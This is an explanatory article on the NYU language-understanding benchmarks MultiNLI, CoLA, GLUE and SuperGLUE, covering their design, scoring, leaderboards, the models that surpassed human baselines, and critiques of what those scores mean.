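# GLUE, SuperGLUE, MultiNLI and CoLA: the NYU language understanding benchmarks and their influence

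## The four datasets and why they were built

MultiNLI, CoLA, GLUE and SuperGLUE are English-language benchmarks for natural language understanding. Each has fixed data and a scoring rule, so researchers can compare different systems on the same tasks. Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) released them between 2017 and 2019, with partners at the University of Washington, DeepMind and Facebook AI Research. MultiNLI and CoLA each cover a single task. GLUE combines those two with seven others under one overall score, and SuperGLUE is its harder successor.

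### One model for each task

In 2017, a researcher who wanted to sort film reviews into positive and negative would usually take an untrained neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and train it on thousands of labelled reviews. A researcher who wanted to detect paraphrases would start again with a new network and new labels. *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* (Bowman, 2019) describes this as the standard practice before GLUE and contrasts it with the goal of a network that "already understands English when it starts learning a new task".

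The route to that goal was pretraining, which means training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text before training it on any particular task. Until 2018 this mostly meant word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Embeddings carry no information about how words combine. In Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, the linguist Tal Linzen gave the example of "a man bit the dog" and "a dog bit the man", which look identical at the level of word embeddings. In early 2018 several teams began to pretrain whole networks on language modelling, where the network reads a run of words and predicts the next one. This requires no labelling, so the training text can run to billions of words. The same network is then fine-tuned, a much shorter stage that continues its training on labelled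 examples of one task.

The field had no good common test of whether such a method works across tasks. The closest was SentEval, a suite by Alexis Conneau and Douwe Kiela. It accepted only systems that first convert each sentence into a single vector, or list of numbers, which ruled out networks that compare two sentences word by word. Several of its tasks were variations on sentiment, and others were nearly solved. Bowman also worried that machine learning researchers from outside the field, who were increasingly trying new techniques on language tasks, did not always pick tasks that were still open problems.

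### Inference across genres

The group's first dataset, MultiNLI, tests natural language inference (NLI). The system reads a premise and a hypothesis, each a sentence, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent" entails "He saw Jon was asleep". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, chose NLI because it isolates the problem of meaning. An NLI system only has to pick one of three labels, whereas a translation system must also produce a whole sentence in another language, so a bad translation score doesn't show whether the system failed to understand the original or failed to produce the translation.

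Bowman and others had already released the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) in 2015. It holds about 570,000 pairs, but every premise is an image caption. Captions describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. The best models were also within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI, which left little room to tell strong systems apart.

MultiNLI, the replacement, has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. The researchers showed each premise to a crowdworker, who wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. This kept the three labels balanced. For the development and test sets, four more workers labelled each pair,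 and the majority of the five labels became the official answer.

Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The test data are split into a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five, so that researchers could measure how well a model transfers to unfamiliar kinds of text.

ESIM, a neural network that roughly matched the best systems on SNLI at the time, scored 86.7% on that dataset. When trained and tested on MultiNLI, it scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. The variety of MultiNLI's text is a more likely cause of this 14-point drop than careless labelling, because individual annotators agreed with the official label about as often in both corpora (89.0% in SNLI, 88.7% in MultiNLI).

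The small gap between the two halves was less expected. It appeared again in the first public contest on the data, which Nangia, Williams and colleagues ran for systems that represent each sentence as one vector (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017). The best single model reached 74.5% on matched text, and no entry lost more than about one point on mismatched text. Nangia and colleagues took this as a sign that the systems had learned something fairly independent of genre. But when Williams and colleagues tested the MultiNLI-trained ESIM on SNLI's captions, it scored only 60.7%, 26 points below the same network trained on captions. Transfer among MultiNLI's ten genres was thus much easier than transfer to captions, which suggests that the five withheld genres were a milder test than their designers had intended.

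### Grammar, and a score that resists guessing

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) tests grammar. At NYU, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman collected its 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including textbooks, articles and a well-known dissertation (*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, 2018). Linguists invent such sentences as evidence for their arguments and mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable to a native speaker. For example, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable, but "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not. The system reads one sentence at a time and judges whether it is acceptable.

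Such examples suit a benchmark well because they come with labels, and an unacceptable example usually differs very little from an acceptable one and fails for a single identifiable reason. Warstadt and colleagues removed four kinds of unacceptable sentence that would have made the test less clear: those that break only a rule taught in school (such as the ban on ending with a preposition), those that are odd only because of facts about the world, those that contain impossible invented words, and those that are wrong only under one particular reading. Seventeen of the publications supply the training sentences, and the other six, like part of MultiNLI's material, appear only in development and testing.

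About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, and this makes plain accuracy a poor measure. A program that answers "acceptable" every time gets about 70% of the answers right and knows no grammar at all. CoLA therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the predicted labels track the true ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

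Here TP is the number of acceptable sentences the system accepts, TN the number of unacceptable ones it rejects, FP the number of unacceptable ones it accepts, and FN the number of acceptable ones it rejects. The result runs from −1 (every answer wrong) to 1 (every answer right), and random guessing gives 0 on average.

If 700 of 1,000 sentences are acceptable, a program that always answers "acceptable" has 700 true positives, 300 false positives and no true or false negatives. Its accuracy is 70%, but its Matthews correlation coefficient is zero divided by zero, because it never rejects anything. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replaced each zero count with a very small number and found that the coefficient tends to 0 as that number shrinks. A second program that accepts 560 of the 700 good sentences and rejects 150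 of the 300 bad ones has an accuracy of only 71%, but its coefficient is about 0.30. To score above 0, a program has to tell the two classes apart rather than just favor the larger one.

The best NYU baseline on CoLA had an accuracy of 77.2% and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.34 on sentences from publications that were also in the training set. On sentences from six other publications, its accuracy was 73.2% and its coefficient 0.28. The model was pretrained to distinguish real English sentences from scrambled or machine-generated ones, then trained on CoLA. When Warstadt and colleagues reduced the CoLA training set, they found that about 300 labelled sentences were enough for the model to learn much of what it learned from the full 8,551. They believed the labels mostly taught the model to apply grammatical knowledge it already had.

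### Nine tasks and one number

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, relies on the idea that when most of the knowledge can come from elsewhere, a small labelled dataset is a useful test of how much a model has already learned. Wang, Singh and colleagues released it in April 2018 with the paper *GLUE*. Alex Wang, Amanpreet Singh and Bowman were at NYU, Julian Michael and Omer Levy at the University of Washington, and Felix Hill at DeepMind. They built the main suite from nine tasks, most of which already existed, and wrote little new test material for it.

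| Task | What the system decides | Training examples (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 4,000 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5? | 7,000 |
| QQP | Are two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | nearly 400,000 |
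| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | 393,000 |
| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | over 100,000 |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail the other? | 2,500 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | under 1,000 |

The range of training set sizes in the last column is deliberate. A network can learn a task from scratch with hundreds of thousands of examples, but probably not with 2,500, so Wang and colleagues expected that competitive systems would have to use knowledge from other tasks or other text. They relied on the scarce data to encourage this and did not require it. Anyone could enter nine unrelated models, one per task, and a system could have any internal design as long as it took in one or two sentences and returned a label or a number.

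The scoring strengthens the incentive. GLUE's overall score is a macro-average, which weights all nine tasks equally whatever their size. If a task has two measures, their average is the task score. WNLI has 146 test items and QQP about 391,000. One more correct answer on WNLI adds about 0.08 points to the overall score, and a system would need well over a thousand more correct answers on QQP to gain as much. A system therefore couldn't get a high overall score by doing well only on tasks with plentiful data. The drawback is that a few dozen odd sentences can change a score that people read as a measure of general ability.

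The baseline models at launch were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. The researchers trained some on each task separately and others on all nine together. The best model was trained on all nine tasks and used attention, which links words in one sentence to words in the other, and ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations that change with context. It scored 69.0 out of 100 in an early version of the paper and 70.0 in the final one.

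The early results gave the bet mixed support. In the network with attention but without ELMo, joint training raised accuracy on the tiny RTE dataset from 51.9%, close to chance, to 61.7%, and lowered it by about two points on MultiNLI. This was the hoped-for pattern, but QNLI, which has plenty of data, gained 30 points, while the Matthews score on CoLA, a small dataset, fell from 15.7 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) to zero. Sharing helped when the tasks had something in common, and training on the other eight tasks evidently did little to help with grammar. On WNLI, no baseline did better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1%.

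Because a system might score well by superficial means, Wang and colleagues added a diagnostic set that does not count towards the overall score. Experts wrote its NLI pairs and tagged each by what makes it difficult: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, or knowledge of the world. Performance is measured with a three-label version of the Matthews correlation, and the best baseline reached 28 out of 100. Many models handled sentences with "all" well, apparently because the word is a strong clue, but did badly where the answer depended on the scope of a quantifier.

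### Eight harder tasks

Pretrained models approached GLUE's estimate of human performance within about a year and then passed it. The group released a replacement, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019), in May 2019. The team was largely the same: Wang, Yada Pruksachatkun, Nikita Nangia and Bowman at NYU, Michael at the University of Washington, Hill at DeepMind, and Singh and Levy, by then at Facebook AI Research. A donation from Eric and Wendy Schmidt helped pay for the work, and DeepMind funded the hosting.

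This time they began with a public call for tasks, which brought in about 30 proposals. A task had to test understanding of English text and have an automatic score that agreed with human judgment. It also needed public training data, a simple format and a licence that allowed redistribution. These conditions removed many candidates. The team then fine-tuned BERT, the pretrained model that Google had released in October 2018, on each remaining task and had people attempt it. They dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT and tasks that people could not do without extensive training. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, which excluded medical notes and scientific papers.

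The SuperGLUE team kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE, RTE and the Winograd schemas behind WNLI. They also repaired the Winograd task. In GLUE's version, sentences from the training set often reappeared in the development set with the opposite label, so a model that memorised its training data could score below chance.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 9,427 |
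| CB | Is the writer committed to the truth of an embedded clause? | 250 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the cause or effect of a third? | 400 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a paragraph are true? | 5,100 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a statement about a news article? | 101,000 |
| RTE | Does one text entail the other? | 2,500 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 6,000 |
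| WSC | Does the pronoun refer to the marked noun? | 554 |

SuperGLUE, like GLUE, uses an unweighted average of task scores. Its inputs include whole paragraphs as well as single sentences and sentence pairs. It also relies more than GLUE on tasks with little training data. Only ReCoRD has more than 10,000 training examples, and three tasks have fewer than 1,000. SuperGLUE includes neither MultiNLI nor CoLA.

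On SuperGLUE, BERT fine-tuned separately on each task averaged 69.0, close to the scores of GLUE's first baselines. A second version, trained on related datasets before fine-tuning, averaged 71.5. For three of the tasks the related dataset was MultiNLI, which raised accuracy on RTE from 71.6% to 79.0%.

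## The GLUE leaderboard and the models of 2018 and 2019

GLUE came with a public online leaderboard that ranked systems by the macro-average of their task scores. Researchers downloaded the test questions, ran their system on them and uploaded its answers. A server compared the answers with the correct labels, which entrants could not see, and returned the score for each task and the macro-average. Wang and colleagues modelled this on existing competitions, such as those on the data science website Kaggle.

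Hidden labels stop a team from training on the test answers, but the team can still learn a little about them from each score. GLUE therefore limited users to two submissions a day, and SuperGLUE kept this limit and added another of six a month. The Winograd test set, used in both suites, has 146 two-way questions. A team that changed one answer per submission and watched whether its score rose or fell could work out every label in about 73 days under GLUE's limit, but would need about two years under SuperGLUE's. The server was only a partial safeguard, because only four of GLUE's nine test sets had labels that had never been public.

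Other groups had made most of SuperGLUE's datasets, so Wang and colleagues would list a paper on the leaderboard only if it named and cited each dataset it used. Entrants could train on almost any outside data but could not use the test questions during development or build a system that combined information from several test questions.

### From GPT to BERT

In 2018 OpenAI and Google used GLUE to demonstrate two influential pretrained models, GPT and BERT. Both are Transformers, networks that combine the words of a text mainly through attention. GPT learns by predicting the next word, so it can use only the words to the left. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) changed the pretraining task in *BERT* so that the network could use the words on both sides. They picked 15% of the words at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover them from the surrounding text. They also trained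 it to tell whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

GLUE's format suited this approach well because its tasks have such simple inputs and answers that Devlin and colleagues could adapt BERT to each one by adding a single output layer. When a task had two sentences, they joined them into one sequence so that attention could link any word in one sentence to any word in the other. This would not have been possible in SentEval, which required a single vector for each sentence. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, Google's machine for training neural networks, whereas pretraining the larger version of BERT took four days on 16 of them.

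GLUE's best baseline scored 70.0 at launch. GPT reached 72.8 and BERT 80.5 (the SuperGLUE paper gives 80.2). BERT led GPT by about 14 points on RTE and 15 on CoLA, both small datasets, but by only about two on the much larger Quora dataset. This fits the GLUE team's expectation that models already trained on language would have an advantage when task data was scarce. By 24 May 2019, the top score was 83.9, according to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019).

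### How one small task supplied half of a gain

The system that scored 83.9 was Microsoft's MT-DNN, a version of BERT fine-tuned on several tasks together. It appeared on the leaderboard as "BigBird" but is unrelated to the later model for long texts of the same name. Nangia and Bowman list its scores beside BERT's. The table below averages the two measures where a task has two.

| Task | BERT | BigBird | Gain |
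|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 0.7 |
| MRPC | 87.4 | 89.7 | 2.3 |
| STS-B | 87.1 | 89.3 | 2.2 |
| QQP | 80.7 | 81.2 | 0.5 |
| MultiNLI | 86.3 | 87.7 | 1.4 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 95.8 | 3.1 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 85.1 | 15.0 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| **Overall** | **80.5** | **83.9** | **3.4** |

RTE rose by 15 points. Because it is one of nine equally weighted tasks, this added about 1.7 points (15/9) to the overall score, which is half of the total gain, even though RTE has under 1% of GLUE's test questions.

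An equal-weight average therefore gives a team good reason to work on whichever task has the most room for improvement, however small it is. Counting every test question equally would be worse, because Quora's question pairs would then make up about 92% of GLUE. BigBird's overall gain would shrink to less than one point. Wang and colleagues kept equal weights for SuperGLUE because they had no fair way to choose others.

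BigBird's designers trained it jointly on all the sentence-pair tasks, and Nangia and Bowman attribute its gain on RTE to the MultiNLI training. GLUE's designers had hoped to encourage such transfer. But RTE and MultiNLI are two versions of the same task, so the gain is weaker evidence of general ability than a 3.4-point rise on a nine-task suite might suggest.

Part of the QNLI gain came from a revised test set, which the GLUE team released between the two submissions. BERT's own score rose by 1.6 points on the new version.

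### The Winograd task

BigBird's 65.1 on WNLI is the score for giving the majority answer, "not entailed", to every question. For about a year no system did better. The task has only 634 training pairs, and the original sentences were written so that simple word statistics would not give away the answer. The GLUE baselines did so badly that Wang and colleagues replaced their predictions with the majority answer. On the development set, with its reversed labels, two of the jointly trained baselines got only 9.9% right.

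Several teams concluded that the data was at fault. Devlin and colleagues called it "the problematic WNLI set", submitted the majority answer for it, and left it out of the average in their paper, so they report 82.1 for BERT as well as the official 80.5. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) also leaves out WNLI and warns that its average is not comparable with the leaderboard's.

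Nangia and Bowman disagreed. Crowdworkers answered 95.9% of the WNLI test questions correctly, so the questions made sense to people. Nangia and Bowman described small training sets without simple cues as a "blind spot" of current networks. By mid-2019 several teams had raised the best score to 90.4% through data augmentation, which here meant generating extra training examples by rule. The development set did have a design flaw, but machines could do the task once they had more training examples.

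The rise from 65.1% to 90.4% came from only 37 more correct answers, but it raised the overall GLUE score by 2.8 points, nearly as much as BigBird had gained over BERT on all nine tasks together.

### MultiNLI as training data

BigBird learned from MultiNLI and RTE at the same time. Jason Phang, Thibault Févry and Bowman had already tried a simpler method called STILTs. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a task with plenty of labelled data, then fine-tuned it again on the small target task. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* lists GLUE scores for GPT with and without this extra stage. The RTE score rose from 56.0 to 69.1, while the scores on MultiNLI and QNLI, which have large training sets, each fell by about a point.

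MultiNLI became a common choice for the intermediate stage, so a dataset that the group had built as a test was also used for training. SuperGLUE's second baseline, BERT++, used it this way for three tasks. BERT++ scored 7.4 points higher than plain BERT on RTE and about eight points higher on the average of the two measures for CB, which also tests entailment and has even less training data. On BoolQ, a question-answering task with more data than either, it scored only 1.6 points higher.

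These three tasks account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points between the two baselines' overall scores. MultiNLI helped most on new tasks that resembled it and had little data of their own. SuperGLUE scores therefore still depended partly on MultiNLI, even though it was no longer one of the tasks.

### What a shared ranking made easier

The main argument for a leaderboard is that it makes models easy to compare. Devlin and colleagues showed that BERT was better than GPT and the earlier systems without rebuilding them. They compared BERT's scores with those systems' published scores, which came from the same test questions and server.

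The smaller version of BERT has about as many parameters as GPT (110 million) and nearly the same design, except that it can use the context on both sides of a word. Without WNLI, it averaged 79.6 on GLUE against GPT's 75.1. BERT had also trained on about four times as much text, so the reason for the difference was not clear from the scores alone. Devlin and colleagues ran further experiments, removing one feature at a time, and attributed most of the improvement to the new pretraining tasks and the two-sided context.

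GLUE probably also sped up the adoption of transfer learning, the reuse of what a model learned on one task or body of text for another. A researcher could see from one number that the same pretrained network, with small changes, beat specialised systems on many tasks. How much of the shift GLUE caused is unclear. BERT also set records on question-answering tests outside GLUE, and its developers released the code and pretrained models, so the method would likely have spread without GLUE.

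Researchers kept using the datasets after the leaderboard contest ended. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for fine-tuning models efficiently, uses eight of the nine GLUE datasets, all but WNLI, and seven from SuperGLUE.

### What a ranking leaves out

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy gives no credit for anything else. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) analyse this using the economic idea of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. They identify three differences between what raises a model's rank and what makes it useful to the people who build and use language software.

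Small improvements often do not count on a leaderboard. If a simple system scores 81% on a task and the leader scores 92%, a lightweight model at 85% could be useful to many people, but it will not top the ranking. A model's size, energy use and latency (the time it takes to answer) do not affect its rank either, so a model too expensive for most people to run can still come first. Nor does a model rank higher for coping better with unfamiliar text or for working equally well for different groups of people.

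Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that leaderboards helped produce more accurate models, and that researchers built more efficient ones even though the rankings didn't reward efficiency. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance. This somewhat weakens the complaint about efficiency, since developers of small models could still use GLUE's data to show how little accuracy they had given up. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose only that leaderboards require entrants to report size, energy use and latency, so that users can rank the models by their own priorities.

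SuperGLUE added a test for gender bias, the Winogender diagnostic, which does not count towards the overall score. It measures whether a model's answer stays the same when a pronoun changes gender. The BERT baseline gave the same answer for 97.8% of the pairs, but its accuracy was only 51.7%, about what guessing would give. A model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score on this measure, so the score can be misleading on its own.

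The ranking also depends on which tasks the designers chose. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) reranked about 55 models by their SuperGLUE scores on subsets of the tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks out of eight, six different models came first, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed in their top three.

This is a serious problem when scores are close, and most of these 55 models were variants of the same Transformer design. It matters much less when one system is better on every task. BERT beat GPT and the earlier systems on all eight GLUE tasks that Devlin and colleagues reported, so it would have ranked first among them on any selection of those tasks.

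*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) looks instead at how the scores are combined. With a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results more than a plain average does, the human baseline on SuperGLUE moves from third place to first, ahead of Microsoft's later model DeBERTa. However, the paper's geometric means also include SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, which the official average leaves out. On the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa would stay ahead of the human baseline under a geometric mean, by about 89.9 to 89.1. The order changed because of the extra tasks rather than the new formula, which supports Dehghani and colleagues' argument.

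Dehghani and colleagues also worry that researchers use GLUE out of habit. They checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and every one used GLUE. Once a benchmark is this common, reviewers expect to see it, and a new method has to do well on it to get attention. Seven of GLUE's nine tasks compare two pieces of text, which favours networks like BERT that can link words across both. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that researchers might have put more effort into other designs if the benchmark had used different, equally reasonable tasks.

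Some evidence suggests that GLUE's format influenced how people thought about pretraining. The model in *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* learned from whole paragraphs. One version matched GPT with STILTs overall but did much worse on two of the sentence-pair tasks. Its developers expected pretraining on text arranged more like the final tasks to help.

### Versions in other languages

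Researchers have since built versions of GLUE for many other languages, including Chinese, French, Korean, Japanese and Arabic, and the XNLI dataset extends MultiNLI to 15 languages. Multilingual suites cover up to 50 languages, but *skLEP* (2025), which presents a Slovak benchmark, notes that the most prominent ones supply training data only in English, so they mainly test transfer from English. Translating the original tasks is the easiest way to make a new version, but it can damage them. When Plum, Körner and colleagues (2026), in *LTZGLUE*, used a language model to improve a machine-translated Luxembourgish RTE, a second model flagged nearly 10% of the labels as wrong, often because the first had "corrected" deliberate contradictions. Grammaticality judgments are even harder to translate, since a mistake in English may not be one in another language. Nyachhyon, Sharma and colleagues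 (2024), in *Consolidating and Developing Benchmarking Datasets for the Nepali Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, nevertheless translated CoLA with a language model and corrected the poor translations by hand. Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021), in *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, excluded translated examples and collected 9,722 sentences from Italian linguistics publications, and Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki (2023), in *JCoLA*, collected 10,020 from work on Japanese. For Turkish, Altinok (2025), in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, used native Turkish text for every task except sentence similarity, and left out WNLI.

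## How machines passed the human baseline, and what saturation means

A leaderboard ranks systems against one another, but measuring how much room for improvement is left requires a human score. Nangia and Bowman supplied one for GLUE in 2019. The crowdworkers they tested scored 87.1, against 83.9 for BigBird, the best system at the time. Another system passed the crowdworkers' score less than two months later.

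### How people scored 87.1 on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman used the same procedure for all nine tasks. Each worker read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, and could check each answer against the official label. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. For the real test, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 questions at random from each test set, except the much smaller WNLI set, where they used nearly all the questions. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human one. On STS-B, where the answer is a number, they averaged the five answers.

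They called the result a conservative estimate because they expected better-prepared people to score higher. CoLA provided direct evidence for this. The crowdworkers' Matthews score was 66.4, whereas five linguistics PhD students tested by Warstadt and colleagues had scored 71.3 on a sample of 200 sentences.

Relative to machines, the workers did worst on Quora's question pairs, where they scored about 11 points below BigBird. Nangia and Bowman did not have the instructions used for the original labels and could not find a simple rule that matched the labels. BigBird could learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 labelled pairs, compared with 20 for the workers.

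To see how much unclear instructions mattered, Nangia and Bowman looked only at questions on which all five workers agreed. On those questions, the human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This suggests that unclear instructions mattered, but choosing questions on which people agree is likely to favour people however clear the instructions were.

They also limited BERT to 500 labelled training examples per task, and its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. With 1,000 examples, it did worse than the workers on the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and Quora, where it had beaten them with the full training sets. Its advantage on those tasks therefore depended on training on far more examples than the workers had seen.

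### XLNet passes the GLUE baseline

By early July 2019, less than 15 months after GLUE's release, a pretrained model called XLNet had scored 88.4 on the benchmark, 1.3 points above the human estimate. Wang and colleagues noted that it outperformed humans on four of the nine tasks.

A lead of 1.3 points is small enough that the choice of human testers matters. If the crowdworkers had matched BigBird on Quora's question pairs, the human average would have been 88.3, almost the same as XLNet's. Using the linguists' CoLA score as well would have raised it to 88.8, and people would still have been ahead. By January 2021 the top GLUE score was 90.8, above even this adjusted human average.

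Progress was also uneven. On GLUE's diagnostic set, the best result in mid-2019 was 42 out of 100, compared with 80 for people. Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress well, though its larger goal was far from met.

### SuperGLUE lasts about 20 months

SuperGLUE had a human baseline from the start. Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and measured the rest themselves. Their workers labelled up to 30 practice examples, and only those who scored at or above the median could continue. Five workers then answered each of 100 random test questions per task, or the whole test set for the Winograd task, and the majority answer counted.

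On SuperGLUE, humans averaged 89.8, and BERT++, the stronger of the two BERT baselines, scored 71.5. The gap was wide partly because Wang and colleagues had dropped candidate tasks on which BERT came close to human performance. Even so, they expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close.

In August 2020, Barnett (2020) posted a question about SuperGLUE on the prediction website Metaculus, *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*. The combined forecast of 37 participants was 11 March 2021, but the question resolved ten weeks earlier, on 30 December 2020.

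Two systems, Google's T5 + Meena and Microsoft's DeBERTa, were above the human score in early January 2021. DeBERTa is a BERT-style model that represents each word with two vectors, one for its content and one for its position. According to Microsoft, a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, and an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, scored 90.3. The single model had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 11 billion for Google's earlier T5.

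Bowman told VentureBeat that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect further progress, "at least beyond a small remaining margin". He credited the result to advances in pretraining and fine-tuning. No successor was planned in the near term.

Microsoft called the result a milestone but wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. Its researchers pointed out that people can take on a new task with few or no examples. Nangia and Bowman had already found BERT weak at this when they trained it on small datasets.

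### Does a higher score mean better than people?

A system's score of 89.9 against 89.8 for people shows that the system is better at these tasks only if the two scores come from comparable tests, the people had a fair chance to do well, and the official answers are correct. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found problems with all three conditions.

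They compared the human baseline with the five systems that then had the highest SuperGLUE averages. The table gives the range of those systems' scores on each task. For tasks with two measures, it shows F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the system finds.

| Task | People | Five top systems | Best system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
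| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.5 to 92.4 | 3.4 |
| CB | 95.8 | 94.4 to 98.6 | 2.8 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 97.4 to 99.4 | −0.6 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 88.2 to 89.6 | 7.8 |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 94.2 to 96.4 | 4.7 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 92.6 to 96.0 | 2.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.1 to 77.7 | −2.3 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 to 98.6 | −1.4 |

**Different questions.** Systems answer the full test set, but on most tasks people answered only a sample. BoolQ is the extreme case, with 100 questions out of 3,245, or about 3%. If people get 89 of 100 right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error from testing only a sample, is

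√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The best of the five systems on BoolQ scored 92.4, which is 3.4 points above the human baseline. The system's score also has a small error, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. The lead is barely one standard error, and a clear difference usually requires about two. Comparing the system with people on the same 100 questions would have been a fairer test.

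This uncertainty also affects the overall score. BoolQ is one of eight equally weighted tasks, so an error of 3.1 points on it moves the human average by about 0.4 points, four times the single DeBERTa model's lead over people.

Sampling error can hide a machine's advantage as well as exaggerate it. On COPA, people answered all 100 of their questions correctly, but a group with a true error rate of up to about 3% could plausibly do the same, so their 0.6-point lead may be due to chance. On RTE, where people answered 500 questions, the best system's 2.4-point lead is just over two standard errors. Chance cannot easily explain the 7.8-point lead on MultiRC.

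Pay varied widely among the workers whose scores set the human baselines. The SuperGLUE team paid its workers $23.75 an hour, while the RTE workers got $17 and the ReCoRD workers got $3.60. The pay for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may have lowered the human scores on ReCoRD and MultiRC, the two tasks where machines lead by the most. Two tasks are too few to establish the cause, but the possibility makes the size of those leads hard to interpret.

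The human scores were also calculated in different ways. Most are based on majority votes, but the WiC score is the average of individual results, which ranged from 79% to 82%. Majority voting favours people in the comparison with machines, because it cancels out one person's mistakes and so probably gives a higher score than a typical worker would get alone.

Some of SuperGLUE's official labels are wrong. One MultiRC question asks what factors change the motion of a moving object, and the labels mark "Mass of the object" as true but "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader would give both the same answer and so get one of them wrong. A system could get both right if it had learned some accidental pattern in the training data. In a BoolQ example, the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with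 it is bad. Declerck and colleagues looked for errors in tasks where the human score seemed suspiciously low, so their examples don't show how common errors are in SuperGLUE as a whole.

A human baseline also depends on which people are tested. The SuperGLUE baseline came mostly from crowdworkers with a few minutes of practice, whereas IBM's Deep Blue played chess against the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

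Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, and that the opposite claim, that people were still better, was equally unproven. The scores support the narrower claim that, after fine-tuning, the best systems reproduced the official labels about as well as briefly trained workers did, and better on some tasks.

### A definition of saturation

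A benchmark can still be useful after models pass the human baseline. GLUE's top score rose by 2.4 points in the 18 months after XLNet did so, which shows that the benchmark could still register some differences between systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves human scores out of its definition of saturation. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are that close but well below that level, it calls this stagnation, which a better model may end.

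WNLI is a clear example of stagnation. Its best score stayed at 65.1% for about a year, then jumped once teams had more training data. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite a more recent example, the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the spread of the top five scores with the uncertainty in those scores. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of test questions, the calculation is:

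SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference between the two scores, and R is the number of standard errors between them. When all five scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the scores spread out, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, values from 0.7 to 0.9 high, and values above 0.9 very high.

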